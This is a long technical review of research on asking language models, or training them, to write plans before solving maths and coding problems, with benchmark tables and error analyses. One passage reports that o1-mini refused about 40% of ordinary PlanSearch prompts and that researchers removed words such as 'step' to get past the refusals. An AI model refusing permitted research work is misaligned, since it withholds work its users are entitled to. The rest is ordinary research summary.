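| Dataset | "Step by step" | Plan | Plan, longer prompt (PS+) | Worked examples |
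|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| AddSub | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| AQuA | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| SingleEq | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Average | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

The model wrote out its reasoning under every prompt, so the comparison is a fair test of the plan. Asking for a plan improved accuracy on all six datasets, by 2.5 points on average. PS+, which adds further instructions, gained another 3.8 points. On the common-sense and symbol tasks, PS+ beat the step-by-step prompt by 1.6 to 10.4 points, but Wang and colleagues left the shorter planning prompt out of those comparisons, so the results don't show how much the plan contributed.

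The wording of a prompt can matter more than whether it asks for a plan. When the researchers told the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, without planning, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.4% to 50.5%. This suggests that the additional instructions don't help on their own. But that single sentence also changed accuracy by 5.9 points, while asking for a plan added 1.8 on the same dataset. On AQuA, three versions of the longer prompt asked for a plan in nearly the same words but scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%. The main results use the highest score, which probably makes PS+ look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

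Wang and colleagues also sorted the model's mistakes on 100 GSM8K problems into three categories:

| Prompt | Calculation errors | Missing steps | Misunderstood the problem | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Step by step" | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| Plan | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

The plan on its own prevented three of 46 mistakes, two of which were missing steps, and this fits the idea that an outline works as a checklist. Neither prompt did much to reduce the largest category of mistakes, misunderstanding the problem, and a model that misreads a question will usually plan for the wrong one. The experiment provides little evidence about foresight, because none of the categories describes an early choice that turned out badly later, and GSM8K problems are short and rarely require planning far ahead.

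In 2023, planning also gave much smaller gains than majority voting over repeated attempts, though voting used more tokens. With ten answers to each GSM8K question, voting raised the step-by-step prompt's accuracy by about 14 points, to 70.7%. PS+ reached 73.7% with the same voting, so it kept its advantage.

### Splitting a problem into parts

A year earlier, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had tried a more structured approach in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first breaks a problem into a list of easier ones, then solves them in order, with the earlier answers in its prompt. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", for example, it first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the "g" from "learning" to get "keg".

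They compared this with an ordinary chain of thought, using a GPT-3 model trained on code. In one test, SCAN, the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters of 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| Last letters of 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2 | 99.7 |
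| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| GSM8K, two steps | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1 | 45.2 |

The method was most impressive on tasks where a problem of any length splits in the same way. The researchers' examples showed how to split the problem, so the model only had to imitate them. The model also solved each part in a separate run, so the outline wasn't the only difference from chain-of-thought prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't close the gap when given eight examples instead of two, and still joined the letters correctly for only 38.4% of the 12-word lists.

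The GSM8K test is closer to plan-first prompting. After seeing one worked example, the model wrote the list of smaller questions and their solutions in a single pass. The two prompts differed only in whether the example included the list. Including it raised accuracy by 1.5 points overall. Accuracy rose by 6 points on problems with at least five steps and fell by 2 points on two-step problems, as one would expect if an outline mainly helps a model keep track of a long solution.

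Zhou and colleagues found that, given a handwritten list of the right smaller questions, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. They don't find this surprising, since splitting a problem correctly essentially solves it. But the result suggests that the model's main difficulty was finding the plan, and a prompt that asks for a plan still requires the model to find one.

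### Plans for programs

Planning might help more with code, because a program's structure depends on decisions the programmer makes at the start. Jiang and colleagues gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 eight worked examples of plans, then asked it to write a short numbered plan and a program that followed it. One task was to find the nth Fibonacci number that is also prime. Without a plan, the model wrote a program that calculated Fibonacci numbers but didn't check whether they were prime. When it wrote a plan first, it separated the two requirements and included a function to test for primes.

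HumanEval is a set of short Python problems with tests that check each program. The researchers used eight problems as examples and tested the model on the other 156. The table gives the percentage solved and the average number of tokens the model wrote per problem.

| What the model writes | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 48.1 | 75.0 | 42 |
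| Code, after seeing solved problems | 52.6 | – | – |
| Chain of thought, then code | 53.9 | 68.6 | 124 |
| Plan, then code | 60.3 | 76.3 | 111 |
| Plan, then chain of thought, then code | 56.4 | – | 185 |
| Code, from a plan based on the correct program | 74.4 | 89.1 | – |

Planning scored 12.2 points higher than direct coding, but 4.5 of those points came from seeing solved problems, not from planning. It scored 6.4 points higher than a chain of thought, a difference of ten problems. Extra computation can't explain this second gain, since the model wrote slightly less when it planned. Shortening the plans to a few keywords raised accuracy slightly, to 61.5%.

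However, the chain of thought in this experiment was unusual. The researchers had a model write its examples as detailed comments on finished programs, so the steps described code line by line and did little to break the problem down. The row with both a plan and a chain of thought is a better test of what a plan adds, because it can be compared with chain of thought alone. In that comparison, the model solved only four more problems with the plan.

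With ten attempts, planning's advantage over direct coding shrank to 1.3 points. Jiang and colleagues had the model write one plan for each problem and then sampled ten programs from that plan, so if the plan was wrong, all ten attempts started from the same mistake.

Planning helped most on the problems that GPT-4 had rated hardest, where accuracy rose from 31.1% to 50.2%. On the easiest problems, it rose from 65.2% to 71.2%. An older model with 13 billion parameters could follow a good plan but not write one. Its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 30.1% with its own plans, but rose to 44.9% with plans written by the larger model. The plans in the last row of the table were better still, but a model had written them after seeing the correct program, so they contained part of the answer.

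### Many plans instead of one

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, tested how much success depends on the choice of plan. They took 75 programming problems that GPT-4o-mini solved some of the time, had it write five outlines for each, and generated 25 programs from every outline. Success rates for individual outlines moved towards 0% or 100%, so success depended heavily on the outline, and trying again with the same one was often a waste of effort.

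Their method, PlanSearch, makes the model try many different outlines:

1. The model writes several observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, including one with none. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. The model derives new observations from each combination, and the program combines these in the same way.
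4. From each result, the model writes a solution in ordinary language. It then criticises this solution as though it were wrong and writes another.
5. The model turns each solution into pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) and then into Python.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs for each problem. The researchers compared it with repeated sampling, in which the model writes a program directly each time, and with IdeaSearch, in which it writes one outline per attempt without the list of observations. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems published after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended. A problem counts as solved if at least one program from 200 attempts passes every test.

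| Model | One attempt, no outline (%) | 200 attempts, no outline (%) | 200 attempts, IdeaSearch (%) | 200 attempts, PlanSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

Outlines made repeated attempts much more productive for the four standard models, and most of the improvement came from writing a new outline for each attempt. PlanSearch added another 3 to 7 points by making the outlines more varied.

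With only one attempt, PlanSearch often did worse than writing the program directly. A model that has to come up with unusual ideas will choose its best idea less often. To see why this can still pay off, take a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. Its chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary methods and three problems. On each attempt, the first method has a 0.1%, 70% and 90% chance of solving the three problems, and the second has a 5%, 10% and 25% chance. The first method therefore averages 53% on a single attempt, and the second 13%. After 20 attempts, the first method has almost certainly solved two problems but has only a 2% chance of having solved the other. Its average is then 67%, compared with 84% for the second method.

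This advantage helps only someone who can recognise a correct program. Programming problems usually come with a few public tests, and when the researchers discarded programs that failed these, PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only 20 submissions to reach 77.1%. An essay or a business decision may have no such test.

Comparing the methods at equal numbers of attempts also favours PlanSearch, because it uses about 1,428 tokens per program, compared with 244 for a program written directly. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. Writing programs directly did better until about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough for roughly seven PlanSearch programs or 41 written directly, after which PlanSearch did better.

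The single-plan experiments and PlanSearch are consistent. Writing a plan makes an early choice visible but doesn't do much to ensure that the choice is right. Because the choice takes up only a few lines of text, a program can deliberately vary it with little compute. The resulting gain comes from search, and is little evidence of whether the model looks further ahead when it writes any particular plan.

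### Whether the gain survives in newer models

The models in these experiments are old. A newer test by Wang and Zhang compares ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with a prompt that tells the model to analyse the problem, make a plan and then solve it. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the most common of a model's 16 answers was correct. It covers two of the four small models they tested, both without further training.

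| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B, chain of thought | Qwen 2.5 7B, plan first | Qwen 3 4B, chain of thought | Qwen 3 4B, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Minerva-Math | 40.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 | 43.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.1 | 40.8 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| MATH-500 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.7 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The only large difference, for Qwen 2.5 on AIME 2025, amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. All other changes in the table were less than one point in either direction. There is now little room for improvement on GSM8K, where the original Plan-and-Solve prompt had added 1.8 points, but there was no real gain on the harder OlympiadBench either.

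Planning could improve single attempts without improving the majority vote. Wang and Zhang also counted the problems for which at least one of the 16 answers was right. By this measure, planning raised Qwen 2.5's score from 57.5% to 61.3% on OlympiadBench and from 54.8% to 58.1% on Minerva-Math. Planning seems to have made the model's attempts more varied without improving the most common answer, much as PlanSearch did on a larger scale. Qwen 3's scores on the same measure changed by less than one point.

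Plan quality may be part of the reason. Dou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B's own poor plans could lower its accuracy, while plans from OpenAI's o1 raised it. Both groups later trained models to write better plans.

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 reports a clearer benefit on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that an agent has to repair. Prompting the model to write explicit plans raised its pass rate by 4%. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and without such a prompt it could call one tool after another without writing anything in between. The 4% gain is therefore over a baseline with hardly any written reasoning, and an ordinary chain of thought might have achieved the same. The agent also planned and reflected between its actions, when it had new results to work with, which is different from writing one outline at the start.

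### Reasoning models

A reasoning model can already weigh several approaches in its chain of thought, so an instruction to plan might add little. It could even hurt performance if it made the model commit to one approach before exploring the problem.

The PlanSearch results for o1-mini are the most direct evidence on whether asking for a plan helps a model that already reasons before answering. With 200 attempts per problem, o1-mini solved 91.3% of problems using PlanSearch and 90.8% using repeated sampling. With few attempts, PlanSearch did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that already searches in its chain of thought may gain little from another search, and that LiveCodeBench may have become too easy to show a difference.

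The second explanation doesn't seem sufficient. On an extended version of HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 88.9% of problems with repeated sampling, and PlanSearch still raised this to 98.5%. However, the two benchmarks may differ in how hard their last few problems are, and o1-mini was given different prompts from the other models. It refused about 40% of the PlanSearch prompts at first, probably because OpenAI was trying to keep its chain of thought hidden, so the researchers removed words such as "step" and left out the pseudocode. The result is also for one small reasoning model from 2024, so it doesn't show what happens with current ones.

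*Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats advice from an earlier source that reasoning models do best with straightforward instructions, and that techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting may hinder them. This advice is not a result of the paper's physics experiments.

Planning prompts can still help reasoning models with a different kind of decision, such as how to divide one fixed token budget among several questions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), telling five open models to plan this division raised their average coverage of the questions by 0.09 with five questions and by 0.14 with twenty. A hint that they could skip questions helped about half as much, and a hint to recheck answers made no difference or slightly hurt.

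The plan in this experiment covered only how many tokens to spend, not how to solve the questions. It led the models to spread their effort more evenly, but they didn't get better at picking out the questions worth the effort. They still tended to work through the questions in the order they appeared in the prompt.

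## Training models to write plans

Prompting a model to plan doesn't change its weights, so it can only bring out planning the model can already do. Dou and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B was helped by o1's plans but could be hurt by its own, so it could evidently follow better plans than it could write. Training might teach it to write plans as good as the ones it can follow.

Researchers have tried two ways of training models to write plans. In imitation training, a stronger model supplies plans and solutions for a set of problems, and a smaller model learns to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own plans and solutions, and the reward depends on both the quality of the plan and the correctness of the answer. Outcome-only reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives a correct answer full credit even if the plan was poor and the model ignored it.

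### Imitating example plans

In *PLAN-TUNING*, Parmar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write five plans for each training problem in GSM8K and in MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A language model scored the plans, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 80 and led to the right answer.

They trained a smaller model on these plans in two ways. In the joint version, it learned to write the plan, the working and the answer. In the plan-only version, it learned to write just the plan, and an untrained copy of the same model carried it out. A control model learned from ordinary worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the AIME rows are for models trained on MATH and tested on 933 AIME problems.

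| Model and test | Solutions without plans | Joint | Plan-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 81.4 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 65.4 | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, AIME | 14.0 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.7 | 87.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MATH | 53.2 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B, AIME | 5.6 | 19.1 | 31.5 |

One GSM8K problem shows how a plan can help. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The control model correctly calculated the $120,000 increase but added it to the total cost of $130,000, so it got a profit of $120,000. The model trained on plans listed the total cost and the new value of the house as separate steps and got the correct profit of $70,000.

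Planning probably doesn't account for all of the gains in the table, because the control models were weak. Dou and colleagues measured about 91% accuracy for Qwen 3 8B on 500 MATH problems without further training. Their test settings may have differed, but the control's lower score suggests that training on the ordinary solutions made Qwen worse. If so, the plan-only version may have done best on MATH partly because a copy of Qwen without further training wrote the solutions.

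Parmar and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 8B on plans selected only by score, without checking that they led to the right answer. Its accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.3% on GSM8K and from 32.1% to 22.7% on AIME, so apparently a high-scoring plan is not always useful. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found the same with agents, for which the correlation between a plan's judged quality and task success was at most 0.18. On ALFWorld's household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's step-by-step plans got the highest quality scores and led to success 64% of the time. Its search-based plans scored lower but succeeded 91% of the time.

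It isn't clear how well such training carries over to other problems. In the joint version, training on GSM8K and MATH together lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about two points and raised it only slightly on MATH. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan, Not Just Solve*, trained a model on the same two datasets and report gains outside mathematics, including 12.2% on the programming problems in HumanEval and 8.6% on the science questions in GPQA.

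### Replacing the outline with codes

Written plans vary a great deal in wording, even when they describe the same step, and a model that imitates them has to learn all that variety. Chen and Niu (2026), in *iCLP*, tried to avoid this by compressing each plan into six codes:

1. DeepSeek-V3 splits worked solutions into steps and summarises each step as a short plan.
2. An encoder turns each plan into six vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 2,048 entries. A decoder has to reconstruct the plan from these entries, which forces them to preserve its meaning.
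3. The researchers add the codebook entries to the language model's vocabulary as new tokens.
4. The model learns to write six of these tokens before each step, followed by the step itself in ordinary language.

Chen and Niu call the result a latent plan, but the model still writes it out one token at a time, unlike a plan held in hidden activations. It also differs from an outline because the model writes each short plan just before the step it describes.

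The table compares versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the outcome-based reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The models in the first row were trained on MATH, those in the second on GSM8K, and those in the other two rows on the programming problems in CodeContests.

| Test | Untrained | Plans in words | Plans in codes | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
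| MATH | 49.8 | 57.4 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 87.3 | 90.1 | 91.7 |
| CodeContests | 15.8 | 19.4 | 26.7 | 19.2 |
| HumanEval | 53.0 | 56.5 | 66.5 | 53.2 |

Codes worked much better than plans in words, and they beat reinforcement learning on programming but not on mathematics. However, Chen and Niu don't compare them with a model trained on the same solutions without plans. Chen and Niu used DeepSeek-V3 to generate up to 20 new solutions per problem, and some of the gain over the untrained model may have come from these solutions.

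The codes are shorter than written plans, but they don't always reduce total token use. With the codes, the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, used about 13% more tokens on MATH than with an ordinary chain of thought, but about 20% fewer on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems. The main drawback is that people can't read the plan, although the reasoning that follows it is in plain language.

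### Rewarding good plans

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score plans. Parmar and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how similar each plan was to a reference plan, from 0 to 1, and added 2 points for a correct answer. Compared with rewarding only the answer, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 19.9% to 28.4% for Gemma 3 1B and from 84.3% to 86.6% for Qwen 3 4B, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy on AIME from 17.7% to 15.2%. This reward also gives a good plan a low score if it takes a different approach from Gemini's.

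The method that Dou and colleagues propose, PTA-GRPO, judges a plan by how often it leads to the right answer. The model first learns from 10,000 worked solutions, to each of which a larger Qwen model has added a summary as a plan. It then practises on 60,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, it writes four plans and three chains of thought for every plan. If sᵢ is the share of the three solutions under plan i that are correct, the plan's reward is

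plan reward(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ), over all four plans j,

where a smaller τ favours the best plans more strongly. The total reward for each solution is

total = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × plan reward + format reward.

The model gets the format reward for using the required layout and keeping the answer short. For example, suppose the four plans lead to three, two, one and no correct solutions, and τ is 1/3. The plan rewards are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Before the format reward is added, a correct solution gets 1.32 under the best plan and 1.04 under the third-best. The single wrong solution under the second-best plan still gets 0.12, because that plan usually works.

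The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems, over 64 runs.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PTA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.8 | 36.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.2 | 54.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82.2 | 83.1 | 85.0 |

GRPO used the same problems and the same number of solutions per problem, so this comparison is much fairer than the one in *PLAN-TUNING*. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and plans added 0.5 to 3.7 points.

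After reinforcement learning, writing a plan helped only if training had also rewarded the plan. When Dou and colleagues removed the plan reward, Qwen 2.5 7B still wrote plans but averaged 54.6%, about the same as with GRPO. Plans had helped a little at the imitation stage, raising the model's average from 45.0% to 47.4%, but that advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. The quality of the example plans mattered less. When the model being trained produced these plans itself by summarising the solutions, it still reached 57.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on copying a stronger model's plans.

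### Stating the problem before planning

A clear plan can still be based on a misreading of the problem. Wang and Zhang therefore trained models to write a "preplan" before the plan. The preplan describes the type of problem, the tools that might apply and the likely pitfalls, but contains no calculations. For the earlier example, 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, the preplan describes the equation as one that probably factors and includes a warning that each factor gives a whole family of solutions. The plan then uses factoring instead of the riskier quadratic formula.

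Larger models wrote the training examples. Their preplans often slipped into solving the problem, so a rule-based filter gave each one a "spoiler" score from 0 to 6 and discarded those above 2, even if the final answer was right. After imitation training came reinforcement learning with the reward

R = answer + 0.1 × adherence + 0.3 × format − 0.1 × excess spoilers.

A language model scores adherence, or how closely the plan follows the preplan, regardless of the plan's quality. Wrong answers can receive partial credit for a sensible approach.

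Wang and Zhang also retrained the earlier methods on their own data. The table averages their results on five sets of mathematics problems, scoring the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The second-to-last column shows results for models that wrote preplans but were trained without the adherence reward and spoiler penalty.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Plan-Tuning | PTA-GRPO | Preplan, fewer rewards | Preplan, all rewards |
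|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 72.0 | 72.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.9 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

The full training raised these averages by 1.8 to 5.7 points, while prompting the untrained models for the same analysis and plan changed them by between −0.1 and +1.5. GRPO without plans accounts for some of the gain from training, but models trained with the preplan scored 1.5 to 3.6 points higher than those trained with GRPO alone.

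Plan-Tuning and PTA-GRPO each did worse than GRPO on three of the four models. This casts doubt on their original gains, but the retraining of PTA-GRPO doesn't seem to match the original. After the retraining, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged nearly 10,000 tokens per problem, whereas Dou and colleagues had capped its output at 3,500 tokens and rewarded short answers.

The column with fewer rewards matches their ablation, though. Models that wrote preplans but were trained without the two extra reward terms did worse than GRPO in three of four cases. The full method used fewer tokens than GRPO on all four models, so extra computation can't explain its success either.

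Wang and Zhang tested whether the models used their preplans by swapping them during generation. With a preplan from a different problem, Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.2% to 46.8%. With a generic preplan that contained no information about the problem, it fell only to 94.2%. Across the four models, a generic preplan lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points and a mismatched one by 29 to 57. The models had learned to rely on the preplan, but a wrong one could reduce accuracy far more than a good one improved it.

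### Planning one step at a time

An outline written at the start can't reflect what emerges in the model's later reasoning. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, trained models to write each high-level step only when they reach it. A planner writes a short description of the next step, including its goal and the kind of reasoning it needs. An executor then writes the detailed reasoning. A small separate model summarises that reasoning, and the planner uses the summary to choose the next step. The planner and executor are the same language model, with a small set of extra weights switched on for planning.

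As a baseline, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned models to write a complete plan and then carry it out, following the Plan-and-Solve approach. The baseline had only imitation training, so the right comparison is with the multi-level model before reinforcement or preference training. The table gives average accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests, one science test and one logic test.

| Model | Whole plan first | One step at a time |
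|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 46.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 42.2 |

The multi-level model did better by 3 to 4 points, but not necessarily because it could revise its plan. Xiong and colleagues trained all of its executor's weights, but for the baseline they trained only small added modules, which they say aren't enough for learning the long, detailed reasoning. The training examples also came from different teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 for the multi-level model and DeepSeek-V3.2 for the baseline.

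A second stage of training raised the multi-level averages to 54.2%, 66.2% and 66.1%. At selected points in a solution, the model writes alternative next steps, and the researchers complete the solution eight times from each one to estimate how often it leads to a correct answer. If one step is at least about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as another, they train the model to prefer it. The planner and executor both learn from these comparisons.

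The finished model also did better on long tasks. When the researchers put up to ten unrelated problems in one prompt, its accuracy fell more slowly than that of the other models. Part of this seems to depend on the separate planner. When the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the step descriptions itself, average accuracy on the two mathematics tests fell from 58.7% to 55.7%.

### Planning or extra feedback

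All the successful rewards for plans also give the model more feedback than a single mark for the final answer. PTA-GRPO, for instance, gives some credit to a wrong solution if its plan worked on other attempts. A gain over outcome-only training could therefore come from the plan, from the more detailed feedback, or from both.

Xiong and colleagues come closest to separating them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the planner, and with preferences between either whole solutions or individual steps:

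| Average accuracy (%) | Preferences between solutions | Preferences between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without a planner | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| With a planner | 55.3 | 66.1 |

Feedback on individual steps added 7.5 points without a planner, and the planner added 3.7 points without that feedback. Together they added 14.5 points, 3.3 more than the sum of their separate gains. These results suggest that planning helps on its own, but that about half of the total gain comes from better feedback, which would also help a model with no explicit plan.

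More detailed feedback matters most when a model almost never succeeds. *CARL* (2026) trained models to solve planning problems such as Blocksworld, without asking them for an outline. When rewarded only for completing the task, Qwen 3 1.7B learned nothing because none of its attempts earned a reward. With an additional reward for paying attention to the problem's constraints, it gradually improved.

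The models trained to write plans in these studies had between half a billion and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Dou and colleagues found smaller gains for the two Qwen 3 models, which were already good at mathematics, than for the two weaker models. That may mean stronger models have less to learn about planning, but the Qwen 3 models also trained for fewer steps, 150 for the 8B model and 50 for the 14B, compared with 350 for the weaker models.

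## Error analyses: why written plans fail

Models often get a problem wrong even with a written plan in front of them. In the Blocksworld problem described earlier, block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A plan for this problem could fail in four ways:

- The plan is wrong. It tells the hand to stack B on C straight away, which buries A.
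- The plan is right, but the model carries it out badly. It unstacks C from A as planned, then tries to pick up B while the hand still holds C.
- The model ignores the plan. The plan begins by clearing A, but the model's first move is to pick up B.
- The model doesn't revise the plan when a step fails. The hand loses its grip on C, and the model carries on as though the step had worked.

Researchers have measured how often each of these failures happens, but on different tasks and models, so the rates don't show which is most common overall.

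### Changing the plan but not the problem

One experiment in *Think First, Diffuse Fast* shows how much a solver depends on its plan's content. Earl St Sauver, an independent researcher, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, without seeing the answers. LLaDA 8B then tried to solve the problems with either the original plan or an altered one in its prompt. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens over several passes, so the results may not carry over to models that write from left to right.

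| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Change from no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6 | – |
| Real plan | 86.9 | +11.3 |
| Real plan, shuffled | 80.0 | +4.4 |
| Random tokens | 78.2 | +2.6 |
| Right approach, altered numbers | 74.5 | −1.1 |
| Plan for another problem | 71.0 | −4.6 |
| Wrong approach | 59.3 | −16.3 |

Plans with a wrong approach lowered LLaDA's accuracy more than real plans raised it, so LLaDA clearly used what the plans contained. St Sauver also concludes that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but not its numbers, because altering the numbers left accuracy only 1.1 points below the result with no plan. But altering the numbers also erased the real plans' entire gain, so either LLaDA copied some of the wrong numbers or the right ones accounted for much of that gain.

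Real plans raised accuracy to 87.2% in the main run, and St Sauver sorted the 169 remaining failures by hand. In 100 of them (59%), the plan was right and LLaDA made a mistake carrying it out. The plan misled LLaDA in 27 cases (16%). In the other 42, the answer was missing or in the wrong format. St Sauver found no case in which LLaDA had ignored the plan.

These categories may understate the harm plans did. With a plan, LLaDA solved 71.4% of the problems it had got wrong without one, but failed on 7.7% of those it had got right, or about 230 problems gained and 77 lost. Nearly half of the 169 failures were therefore on problems LLaDA had solved without a plan. Some of these could be due to chance, since any change to a prompt can change an answer, but others may be side effects of plans that looked correct.

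The same plans also helped Llama 3.1 8B, which writes from left to right, though often less than they helped LLaDA. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.7 points on GSM8K. On HumanEval it rose by 1.3 points, while LLaDA's rose by 12.8. Only LLaDA was tested with wrong or shuffled plans. Wang and Zhang found that swapping preplans can hurt left-to-right models too, but training had taught their models to rely on preplans.

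### Writing a plan can take lookahead

A model writes its plan one token at a time, so writing the plan can require the same lookahead that the plan is meant to supply. In the path-star graph with start 7 and goal 8, a plan that begins "go to 9 first" is no easier to write than the answer, because the model has to trace the branch back from 8 either way. A plan to "trace the links back from the goal, then reverse them" is much easier to write because it works for every such graph, so a model that has learned the method can write it without examining this particular graph.

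In Countdown, the model combines numbers to reach a target. A general method doesn't help much, because the hard part is deciding which numbers to combine first. LLaDA solved 19.1% of three-number puzzles without a plan. It did slightly worse with Sonnet's plans cut to 25 or 50 tokens (17.6% and 16.8%), but better with 100 tokens (31.2%) and 150 tokens (39.5%). St Sauver suggests that the short plans had no room for the intermediate values. But a three-number plan that includes those values is already close to a solution, so Sonnet had probably done much of the lookahead itself.

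Plans from weaker models didn't help. With plans by Llama 3.1 8B, LLaDA's accuracy fell to 13.3% on Countdown and 74.0% on GSM8K. LLaDA's own plans made no significant difference on GSM8K. Dou and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen 2.5 7B. A gain from a much stronger model's plan shows that the solver can use a good plan, but it is only weak evidence of what the solver could achieve by planning for itself.

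Misreading the question also causes wrong plans, and it was the most common error that remained with Plan-and-Solve prompting. Other plans are invalid because they break the rules of the task. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) measured how often this happened with agents that call software tools. After one attempt at repair, 23% of planning turns with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen 3 32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. The experiment allowed only one repair per turn, so further attempts might have lowered these rates. Some of the valid plans had unnecessary steps or steps in the wrong order.

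### Correct plans, wrong execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary holds all the facts the model needs.

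The tests used Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to give each total without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen 3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

By the earlier formula for accumulating errors, if a model has accuracy p at each step, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after this many steps:

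H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy would reach 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy would reach 693. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the plan a model can carry out.

In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier totals with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, models were less accurate than at the start even when the history was perfect, so the length of the text contributed to the decline. Models also made more new mistakes when the history contained more errors. The simple formula for accumulating errors assumes a constant error rate, so it is too optimistic for these models. Errors in the history also affected larger models, but not reasoning models.

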